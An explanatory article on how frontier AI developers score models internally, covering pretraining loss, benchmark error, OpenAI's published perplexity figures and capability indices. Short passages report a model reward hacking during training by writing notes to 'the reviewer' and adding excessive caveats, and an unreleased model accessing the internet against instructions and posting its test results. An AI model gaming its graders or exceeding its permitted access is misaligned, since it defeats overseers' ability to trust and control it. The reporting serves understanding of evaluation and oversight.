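# Internal scorecards for frontier AI models: how developers score models in training, and what outsiders can check

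## What an internal scorecard is and what it is used for

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them long before releasing them to the public. An internal scorecard is the set of measurements a developer makes of its own model during and just after training, along with the rules for combining and judging them. The scores help the developer decide whether to continue a training run or go back a few days, which version of the model to keep, when employees may start using it, and whether to release it to customers. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that companies are investing in tests they can run throughout development, and that much of this testing stays in-house.

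"Scorecard" is mostly a generic description, with one exception: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's policy on catastrophic risks, used it as the name of a document. The document was to be a running record of how dangerous OpenAI judged its models to be in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act on its own. Each area got a grade from low to critical, once without safety measures and once with them. By April 2025, when it published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI had renamed these assessments "Capabilities Reports".

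No other developer seems to use the word "scorecard" formally. *Tool School*, a beginner's guide by Stulberg and Khandelwal, uses it for the table of test results that comes with a model launch. An internal scorecard includes far more than that table. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture for his course on refining models after the first stage of training, Lambert estimates that AI labs work to raise their scores on about 50 tests and publish only some of those scores at the end.

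### Scores while the model is still learning

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Every so often, the developer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and scores it.

The most direct score comes from held-out data, which the developer keeps out of training to use as a test. For example, a developer might set aside a few thousand files of code. If each new checkpoint predicts those files better, the model has learned something about code in general, since it has never seen them. The usual measure is log-perplexity, the average penalty per token for the model's predictions (lower is better). OpenAI recently published its own figures, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Keeping test material out of training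 takes work. Lambert recalls that the team behind Tülu 3, an open model, found pieces of well-known tests in popular open training sets.

Developers want a model to do more than predict text, so they also run benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for instance, is a large set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, scored by the share of right answers. *EngGPT2* (2026) uses MMLU to track progress during training. Between step 12,288 and step 16,800 of one run, the model's accuracy rose from 65.68 to 67.02 per cent. Its developers interpret the rise as steady consolidation, but a gain of 1.3 points is weak evidence for that.

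A partly trained model is hard to test because it may know an answer but fail to give it, having not yet learned to follow instructions. The Ling 2.0 developers therefore evaluated benchmarks before relying on them, as *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes. They looked for tests whose scores changed smoothly during training and whose ranking of models matched the ranking after later training. They also averaged the parameters of recent checkpoints so that one unusual checkpoint would not be mistaken for a trend.

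Developers use an internal scorecard to decide whether to continue training, and with what data. In *No Second Run* (2026), the developers stopped two pilot runs, at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, before they began the main one. They assessed both how well the model already scored and how much it could still gain from later training, and used the results to adjust the recipe. For the main run they added new question-and-answer data and changed the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics, books and papers. They argue that a flat benchmark score can hide real progress if the room for later improvement is still growing. That may be right, but a developer could also use this argument to justify continuing whatever the benchmark shows, unless it has decided beforehand how to measure the room for improvement.

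Mid-run scores can also mislead in more ordinary ways. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compares six small Norwegian models, each pretrained on a different body of text, and finds that seemingly minor changes in test setup can lead to very different development decisions. *EvoLM* (2025) compares checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with models trained from start to finish on just 20 or 40 billion tokens. The checkpoints scored consistently worse. A complete run finishes a planned schedule of learning rates (the size of the adjustments to the model), while a mid-run checkpoint is taken partway through one. A mid-run score can therefore understate how well the model would score if the developer wound the run down at that point.

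Testing a checkpoint can also be slow. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), it takes about an hour on tasks where the model has to write out its answers. The paper cuts that to about three minutes with a probe, a small add-on program that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether it would succeed. The predictions are decent but well short of perfect, scoring above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is faultless.

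After pretraining, the developer trains the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This requires a grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For a coding task, the grader may be a program that runs the model's code and checks the output. Graders get things wrong. For example, one official answer in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert-written questions, is that oganesson is the rarest noble gas on Earth. Lambert points out that chemists expect oganesson to be a solid, and that only about five atoms of it have ever existed, all synthetic.

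A faulty grader does more damage in training than in a test, because the model learns from the faults. When the score goes up, the developer has to work out whether the model got better at the task or at exploiting the grader. Gaining a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring is known as reward hacking, and it can set a training run back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, during reinforcement learning of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the habit formed, and changed the tasks. The reward alone would not have prompted that decision, since the model was earning it, so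 someone had to look at what the model was doing.

### Choosing a version, using it, releasing it

Towards the end of training our imagined developer has several good checkpoints and must pick one. Lambert says that labs make this choice, like every other training decision in his course, from benchmark numbers. Suppose one checkpoint solves 320 of 400 tasks, a pass rate of 80 per cent. How far could luck have moved that figure? The standard error of a pass rate answers this:

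√(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. For a pass rate of 80 per cent on 400 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = √0.0004 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. If the developer kept drawing fresh sets of 400 similar tasks, about two in three scores would be within 2 points of the model's underlying pass rate, and about 19 in 20 would be within 4 points. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks.

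If a rival checkpoint solves 326 of the 400 tasks, or 81.5 per cent, it leads by six tasks, or 1.5 points. If each checkpoint had faced its own set of 400, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, nearly twice the lead. Giving both the same tasks usually reduces this error, because hard tasks lower both scores, but a six-task lead is still weak evidence that the rival is better. The formula also assumes the tasks are independent. The developer learns less from twenty tasks built on the same piece of software than from twenty unrelated ones, so overlap of this kind makes the true error larger.

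Models' scores also vary from run to run, because models generate text partly at random. During work on Olmo 3, an open model, Lambert and his colleagues ran each test three times on 14 models. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU and 1.48 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Averaging repeated runs reduces this noise but takes more computation, and it doesn't reduce the element of chance in which tasks the developer chose. As a rule of thumb, Lambert treats a one-point gap between scores in two press releases as noise.

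The harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits, can change scores much more. In one game-like task from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent with no harness and 97.1 per cent with one hand-built for it. Lambert calls this the extreme case, but giving OpenAI's GPT-5.2 three to five times as long on a benchmark of command-line work still raised its score by 6 to 15 points. The developer picks the time limit, and outsiders seldom learn what it was.

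A score also depends on which version of the model was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives results for the final checkpoint with its safeguards in place, unless it states otherwise. For some tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic used a "helpful only" version with no safeguards, because testing a model that refuses to discuss a weapon shows little about whether it could help build one. A reader who mistakes one version's score for the other's will misjudge the model.

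Employees usually get a model before customers do, and developers decide separately whether to give them access. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before opening an early version to wide internal use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had not held such a review before, and it worried that the model might damage the company's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn an unreleased model from internal use. The model had, among other things, accessed the internet against instructions and posted its test results publicly, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

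Release decisions depend on thresholds, which are levels of capability or behaviour at which a developer has said it will act. Under OpenAI's 2023 policy, the company could release a model only if it was graded medium or below after safety measures, and could develop it further only if it was graded high or below. The 2025 version kept two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides.

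A developer can also limit a model's release when no threshold requires it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners because of its hacking skills, and stated that its safety policy had not required this. The final testing can also take several rounds. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes to NPR a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before the decision. If the fixes target the failures found in the first round, the same questions will be easier for the model the second time.

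### Five things a developer can disclose

Suppose the developer announces that its model passed a test of safe behaviour with a score of 80 per cent. The developer could publish or withhold five things: the result; the test questions and their answer key; the test conditions, such as the checkpoint, harness, time limit and number of attempts; the rule for combining several results into one; and the pass mark. How much of this a reader needs depends on what the reader wants to do.

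| | To interpret the score | To repeat the test | To contest the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Needed | Needed for comparison | Needed |
| Test questions | A description and samples may do | Needed in full | Needed if the questions are in dispute |
| Test conditions | Needed in outline | Needed in full | Needed if the conditions are in dispute |
| Combining rule | Needed if the score is a combined one | Needed if the score is a combined one | Needed if several results decide the verdict |
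| Pass mark | Needed only to judge "good enough" | Not needed | Needed |

Repeating a test also requires access to the version of the model that the developer tested. If the developer never shares that checkpoint outside the company, outsiders cannot repeat the test, even with the full set of questions and conditions.

The rule for combining scores can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model scores 90 for following instructions and 60 for honesty, and the pass mark is 70. If the developer averages the two scores, the model gets 75 and passes. If the developer uses the lowest score, the same model fails. OpenAI's 2023 policy used the worst result, so a risk grade of "high" in any one category was enough to hold up deployment until safety measures lowered the grade.

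A critic who knows the rule and the pass mark can argue that the mark is too low without running any tests. To show that the 80 per cent figure is wrong, the critic has to repeat the test or inspect the developer's work. OpenAI (2023) promised that qualified third parties would audit its Scorecard evaluations, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods, on a schedule that its own advisory group would set.

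## Prediction loss as a score for a training run

Before each token of a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Log-perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that did come next. For a text of N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

The bar means "given", and Σ means adding up the terms for all N tokens. Each token adds a term of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token. The term is zero when p = 1 and grows as p falls towards zero. L is the average of these terms, and engineers usually call it the loss. Perplexity is exp(L), which undoes the logarithm.

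Suppose a line of code has four tokens, "return", "total", "/" and "count", and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the losses are 0.693, 1.386, 0.223 and 2.303. They add up to 4.605, so L = 4.605 / 4 = 1.15, and the perplexity is exp(1.15), or about 3.16. On average, the model did as well as if it had chosen among about three equally likely tokens each time. The token "count" accounts for half of the total loss.

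Natural logarithms give a loss in nats, and logarithms to base 2 give it in bits. One bit is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. For example, an explainer from the AI company ZeroEntropy equates a perplexity of 8 with 3 bits per token, or 2.08 nats. Readers need to know the unit of a published loss, because a loss of 1.0 means a perplexity of 2.72 if it is in nats and 2 if it is in bits.

### Watching the loss and forecasting it

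Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its loss, so the developer already computes the loss on training text at every step. The loss on held-out text has to be calculated separately, but this takes little compute. The model reads the text without writing anything, so the developer needs no grader and doesn't have to wait an hour for written answers. The score also works early in a run, before the model can follow instructions. It is less noisy than a pass rate because a thousand-token file yields a thousand scored predictions, while a coding task of the same length yields only one pass or fail.

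To know whether a loss is good, though, the developer needs something to compare it with. The usual yardstick is a forecast from smaller runs. Kaplan and colleagues established the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose plots the programming podcast CoRecursive reproduces: test loss falls as a power law in computation, data and number of parameters. A common form of the law for computation C is

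L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

Here E is a floor that the loss cannot go below, however much computation the developer uses, because some of the text is unpredictable. The developer estimates E, a and b from the small runs. Under this law, every tenfold increase in computation shrinks the part of the loss above E by the same fraction.

Suppose three small models, trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation, finish at losses of 1.50, 1.30 and 1.14. If the floor is 0.50, the parts above it are 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64, so each tenfold increase in computation reduces that part by a fifth. Two more such increases would bring 0.64 down to 0.41, so a run with 10,000 units should end at about 0.91. If the real run is heading for 0.95, the developer has reason to look for bad data or a bug before spending more. The forecast is somewhat uncertain, since a floor of 0.40 would fit the same three points almost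 perfectly and predict 0.90. The small runs also have to be complete, because mid-run checkpoints tend to score poorly.

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) made this kind of forecasting widely known. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of training. It based the prediction on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation and used no partial results from the GPT-4 run. OpenAI reported that the prediction was accurate.

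A model's task performance is harder to forecast than its loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks when they held the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed. A developer could then forecast some benchmark scores without first forecasting the loss. According to the paper, researchers have considered forecasts of task performance unreliable and have concentrated on stand-ins such as loss.

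An average loss can also hide differences between a model's abilities. AfterQuery's *What Happens During Model Pre-Training* points out that the loss can fall steadily while the model's coding improves and its reasoning stalls. AfterQuery sells training data, so it has an interest in the problem, but an average can indeed fall when some of its components don't. Computing the loss separately for different kinds of text makes these differences visible. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for this purpose, on the grounds that a model's perplexity on one kind of text can't be assumed to carry over to others.

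### What OpenAI published in November 2026

Developers rarely publish their loss curves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an exception, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, on 22 November 2026. It charts the losses of OpenAI's base models (models as they stand after pretraining) from GPT-3.5 onwards, all measured on what Hindustan Times describes as a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code. In the text, Pachocki gives figures for only a few points on the chart.

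| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity, if the unit is nats | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to open mathematics problems |
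| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

The body of the post gives no unit for the figures. They are probably in nats, because Pachocki equates log-perplexity with cross-entropy loss, which developers normally compute with natural logarithms. If they were in bits, GPT-3.5's perplexity would be 1.99 instead of 2.69. The choice of unit doesn't change the ranking of the models, but anyone comparing the figures with another company's would need to know the unit.

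Small differences in loss per token add up over a whole file. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is a reduction of 0.23 nats per token, or 230 nats over a thousand tokens, so the later model gives a file of that length a probability about 10^100 times higher. Pachocki prefers to describe the gain as compression. A good predictor can be used to compress text because a program can store each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Again assuming the losses are in nats, a thousand tokens of OpenAI's code would take up about 1,430 bits with GPT-3.5 and 1,100 with the later model.

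Pachocki argues for loss as a metric because it stays useful as models improve. The benchmarks of GPT-2's day were largely useless by the time of GPT-4, because models had come close to full marks, and GPT-2 would have failed today's. He says pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and later techniques such as reinforcement learning draw them out, so a developer who wants advance notice of new abilities should follow the loss. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year. Once it moved to the model at 0.76, he reports, solutions to questions that he and his colleagues had long thought about arrived one after another in a single Slack thread.

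In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) accepts this account but doubts that the falling loss explains the new abilities. Nearly everything about these models improves over time, so a falling loss will accompany any new ability whether or not it produced it. Pachocki himself concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The chart therefore supports a weaker claim than the GPT-4 forecast did, because OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss in advance but matched abilities to losses after seeing both. Pachocki also predicts further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but this can't test the idea unless he names them.

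### From tokens to bytes

Loss is an average per token, and developers split text into tokens differently. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary can represent longer stretches of text as single tokens. The model then makes fewer predictions, but each one covers more text and is harder to get right.

Loss per token is not directly comparable between models that use different tokenizers. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 4,400-byte file (a byte is roughly one character of English text or code) into 1,100 tokens, averaging 4.0 bytes each, and another cuts it into 1,000 tokens, averaging 4.4 bytes. If two models predict the file equally well, each with a total loss of 880 nats, the first has a loss of 0.80 nats per token and the second 0.88. The first model's score is lower only because its tokenizer divides the file into more tokens.

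Dividing by bytes removes the discrepancy:

bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

This assumes that L is in nats. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. The first model scores 0.80 / (0.693 × 4.0) = 0.289, and the second scores 0.88 / (0.693 × 4.4) = 0.289.

In practice, tokenizers differ enough for this to matter. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* adjusted the perplexities of a range of models for their tokenizers, which changed the scores by between 0 and more than 20 per cent. The raw scores favoured models whose tokenizers split text into smaller pieces. Marin's *Perplexity gap analysis* documents open code for a fairer comparison, which scores every byte of a text and lets the user pin the test data to a fixed version.

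However, bits per byte doesn't make scores on different test texts comparable. Code full of repeated boilerplate is easier to predict than a novel, for any model and in any unit. To compare scores, two developers also need to give their models the same amount of preceding text, because a model given the start of a file usually predicts the rest better.

### Is the shape of the curve real?

OpenAI's curve is nearly flat for almost three years and then drops steeply. According to thezvi, base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and began improving again with GPT-5.3. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Thezvi doubts this but allows that Ord could be right.

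GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, and with GPT-4o OpenAI moved to o200k, which has a vocabulary about twice as large. thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for the switch. If o200k cut OpenAI's code into tokens that were 5 per cent longer, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. In that case, there would have been some real progress during the flat stretch. The switch could not explain the later drop, though, unless OpenAI has since changed to a tokenizer with shorter tokens. Pachocki lists differences in test data and training data between companies among the metric's weaknesses, but not differences in tokenizer between generations. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the average bytes per token on the test code for each model.

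According to thezvi, OpenAI has acknowledged that the held-out set is small. How much this matters depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2 nats. With 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the average would be 2 / √10,000 = 0.02, which could obscure the difference between 0.76 and 0.78. With a million tokens, it would be 0.002. Tokens in the same file are related, which makes the real error larger, as it does with benchmark tasks, but testing every model on the same code offsets much of this error when models are compared. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain a large, sustained fall in loss.

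A bigger sample would not make the test broader, since all the text is one company's code. If the snapshot is recent, the code may use software libraries that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, which would give newer models an advantage just because their training data is newer. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because, given their training data, their ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general ability.

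Two accounts by outsiders also suggest that the flat stretch in the chart is real. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, the loss could hardly have changed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less computation in pretraining than its predecessor. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and less to AI systems automating the work.

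### What the loss leaves out

If the flat stretch is real, it exposes a bigger weakness, because the loss barely changed in years when OpenAI's products improved enormously. OpenAI concedes that when a model reasons in writing before answering, its abilities rise drastically but its perplexity stays the same. A metric confined to pretraining misses at least half the picture, in thezvi's view.

Developers need other curves for the reinforcement learning stage. The technical report on the model MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft, 2026) plots the share of competition mathematics and difficult programming problems that the model solves on its first attempt. It smooths these scores by averaging them over three neighbouring checkpoints. Such curves have problems that loss avoids, such as faulty graders and benchmarks that become too easy for the models.

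Pachocki answers that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. That may be true, but it may be of limited use to someone judging a finished model, because two products built on the same base model have the same pretraining loss even if one has had much more training since.

### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki also proposes that developers agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit to not crossing them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He expects AI to contribute to pretraining research, possibly bringing a rush of advances as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety work will keep up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal, according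 to a Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

A limit on loss is attractive mainly because it would count better methods as well as bigger computers. An employee of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made this argument in a personal capacity under the name Tenobrus, in remarks that thezvi quotes. Magic, a small AI developer, claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) to have matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation. If the claim holds up, a cap on loss would treat the two models much the same, even though a cap on computation would treat them very differently.

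O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that loss measures how well a model compresses text and can't show what an agent will do "when handed an API key", the credential that lets a program use an online service. He would rather test in isolated environments whether models complete tasks and respect the limits on their access. His objection is strong against a limit based on loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's actual proposal, which includes other measurements and would make further progress depend on better monitoring. However, the proposal doesn't specify those other measurements, even though it would rely heavily on them.

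A limit would also give developers a reason to make their loss look high, when they normally want it to look low. Switching to tokens 5 per cent longer would raise a loss of 0.76 to 0.80 without making the model any less capable. Measuring in bits per byte would prevent this, but a developer could still leave much of its code out of pretraining, score badly on a test made of code, and teach the model to program later.

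It is also hard to decide where to set the limit, because OpenAI doesn't know the floor of its test data, the loss that remains only because the data is unpredictable. If the floor is 0.50, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 covers 23 per cent of the remaining distance. If it is 0.65, the same fall covers 55 per cent. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in ability, so evenly spaced limits would not mark equal increases in risk.

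### Microsoft's figure and the other developers

Microsoft was the first other company to report a number. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which Microsoft used with OpenAI's permission. In the statement, which thezvi reproduces, Suleyman says the model is in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the figures are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer.

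MAI-2 Base appears to be the model that Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) calls MAI-Base-2. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them at a time. Microsoft pretrained it on 16,000 Nvidia processors over 38 days in August and September.

Using the same text and tokenizer removes the two largest obstacles to comparison. Microsoft's result shows that a second developer can apply OpenAI's measure to its own model, which is more than any company had shown before. But each company scored its own model, so the result is not an independent check of OpenAI's figures. To confirm either number, an outsider would need the test code, the model and the settings, including how much preceding text the model saw. They would also want to know whether Microsoft's training data included any of the test code or close copies of it. This is a fair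 question because the companies are so closely tied. Exame reports that Microsoft is a shareholder in OpenAI and its main cloud partner, and holds a licence to its models and products until 2032.

Other developers can't simply do the same. Suleyman describes Microsoft's access to the test set as a special case, and says that comparisons across the industry may need bits per byte and different test data. He has committed Microsoft to reporting its progress on a common held-out set, but someone would have to assemble one. The set would have to be secret enough to stay out of training data, yet available to every developer that has to report a score.

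*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, an early report in The Vanguard USA, noted that neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's report on it described another developer agreeing to the plan. PYMNTS cites Google DeepMind researchers as saying that a low score does not prove accuracy, but this caution does not address a shared limit. On 30 November, thezvi was still calling on Anthropic and Google to publish their losses. He suggested that securities law might be preventing Anthropic from publishing them until mid-December, following its stock market flotation. He would initially accept figures that can't be compared between companies, since he most wants to see the change from one model to the next within a company.

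## Capability indices that developers compute for themselves

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from later training, and any single benchmark is useful only until models get close to full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposes a capability index for comparing finished models over a longer period. The index gives each model one number, computed from its results on many benchmarks.

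Three of the paper's five authors work at Epoch AI, which uses the method for its public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The other two work at Google DeepMind, which funded the research. Anthropic and OpenAI have since built their own versions.

### From many benchmarks to one number

The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to put pupils' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions on the same scale. For models and benchmarks, the formula is:

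expected score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, along an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The steepness depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a small range of ability, so a is large.

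Take a benchmark of 400 tasks, with a = 1 and D = 1:

| Model's ability (C) | Expected score | Tasks solved out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 200 |
| 2 | 73% | 292 |
| 3 | 88% | 352 |
| 5 | 98.2% | 393 |
| 6 | 99.3% | 397 |

A program estimates the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses from the scores. It starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks this way in a few seconds, using 1,324 scores that covered less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

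The program can work with so many missing scores because some models have taken both easy and hard tests. Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1, and model A scores 88 per cent on it. A's ability must then be 2. A also scores 12 per cent on a hard test. If that test also has a steepness of 1, its difficulty must be 4, because σ(2 − 4) is 12 per cent. Model B scores 50 per cent on the hard test, so its ability is 4. Epoch can then compare B with models that took only the easy test, even though B never took it.

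The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling them all while halving every steepness. To fix the scale, the paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its steepness to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5, in its high setting, 2.65. Epoch uses larger numbers for its public index.

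One way to interpret the index's scores is to compare them with METR's time horizon, which measures how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Across the models with both figures, the index explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks with enough data.

### Why the hardest tests decide the ranking

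A model that moves from an ability of 1 to 2 solves 92 more of the 400 tasks in the table, but one that moves from 5 to 6 solves only four or five more. At a pass rate of 98.2 per cent the standard error is about 0.7 points, or nearly three tasks, so chance could easily mask a one-unit difference in ability.

Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. If 2 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a faultless model scores 98 per cent, and the formula gives it an ability of about 4.9. A model could score higher only by reproducing the errors.

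To separate the two best models, the developer needs a harder test. On a test with a difficulty of 5 and a steepness of 1, the models would score 50 and 73 per cent, again a gap of 92 tasks in 400. The top of the scale therefore depends almost entirely on the hardest tests. Someone with only the scores from the easier tests would find the two models nearly level, and could not reproduce the developer's ranking without knowing which hard tests it used and how each model scored on them.

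Difficulty estimates are least certain for the hardest tests. Model A's 12 per cent on the hard test fits a difficulty of 4 and a steepness of 1 as well as it fits a difficulty of 3 and a steepness of 2. Model B's ability is 4 in the first case and 3 in the second. Scores from more models, especially middling ones, would distinguish between these cases, but few models do well on a new, hard benchmark. Ho and colleagues think that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

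### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own versions

Anthropic introduced its version, the Anthropic ECI or AECI, in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It adapted Epoch's program and combined Epoch's public data with its own. The fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic counts the same model with and without written reasoning as two separate entries. Its description of the method doesn't list the benchmarks, although its chart shows a handful as examples. Anthropic notes that anyone can apply the method to public scores, but they will get different numbers.

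Only a few models and tests connect Anthropic's internal data to the public data, so Anthropic warns that AECI figures are not directly comparable with Epoch's. In the example above, a single model connected the easy test to the hard one, and a wrong guess about the hard test's steepness moved model B by a whole unit. A weak connection between two sets of data can likewise shift all the models on one side together. Comparisons among Claude models should be less affected if those models took many of the same internal tests.

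Three months later, in the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic published these figures:

| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Benchmarks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 67 |

Opus 5 had the highest score Anthropic had ever measured, but Anthropic treats the two models as statistically indistinguishable. Anthropic fixes the scale by setting the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. It refits the whole index whenever it adds data, which slightly changes the scores of older models. A reader who compares a score from the April card with one from the July card may therefore mistake some of the change caused by refitting for progress.

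Anthropic obtained the intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks. The intervals are wide at the top of the index because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, leaving few that could place it precisely. They measure how much the score depends on which benchmarks are drawn from the pool. They don't measure whether the whole pool favours one kind of work, because every random sample would then favour it too. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. A different but equally reasonable choice could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths.

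OpenAI calls its version the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index, or OECI. It appears in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In a review of the card, thezvi found too few data points to decide whether the new models were on the earlier trend or above it. He also noticed that Astra and Sol scored very close together on the index, although they differed substantially on several other tests.

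OpenAI determined that Astra, but not Sol, had reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on narrower tests, such as finding out why a research experiment had failed and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. A developer that relied on the index alone could easily have put both models on the same side of the threshold.

### Reading the pace of progress from the slope

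Anthropic uses its index mainly to judge how fast its models are improving. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably results from automation. In practice, Anthropic looks for the pace of progress to double for a sustained period, and for evidence that AI caused the doubling.

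To measure how fast the index is rising, Anthropic takes each model's best-scoring configuration, keeps only the models that beat every earlier score, and plots them by date. It then fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen break date and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means the index has been rising twice as fast since the break. Anthropic repeats the calculation with the break at each of the three models before the latest one.

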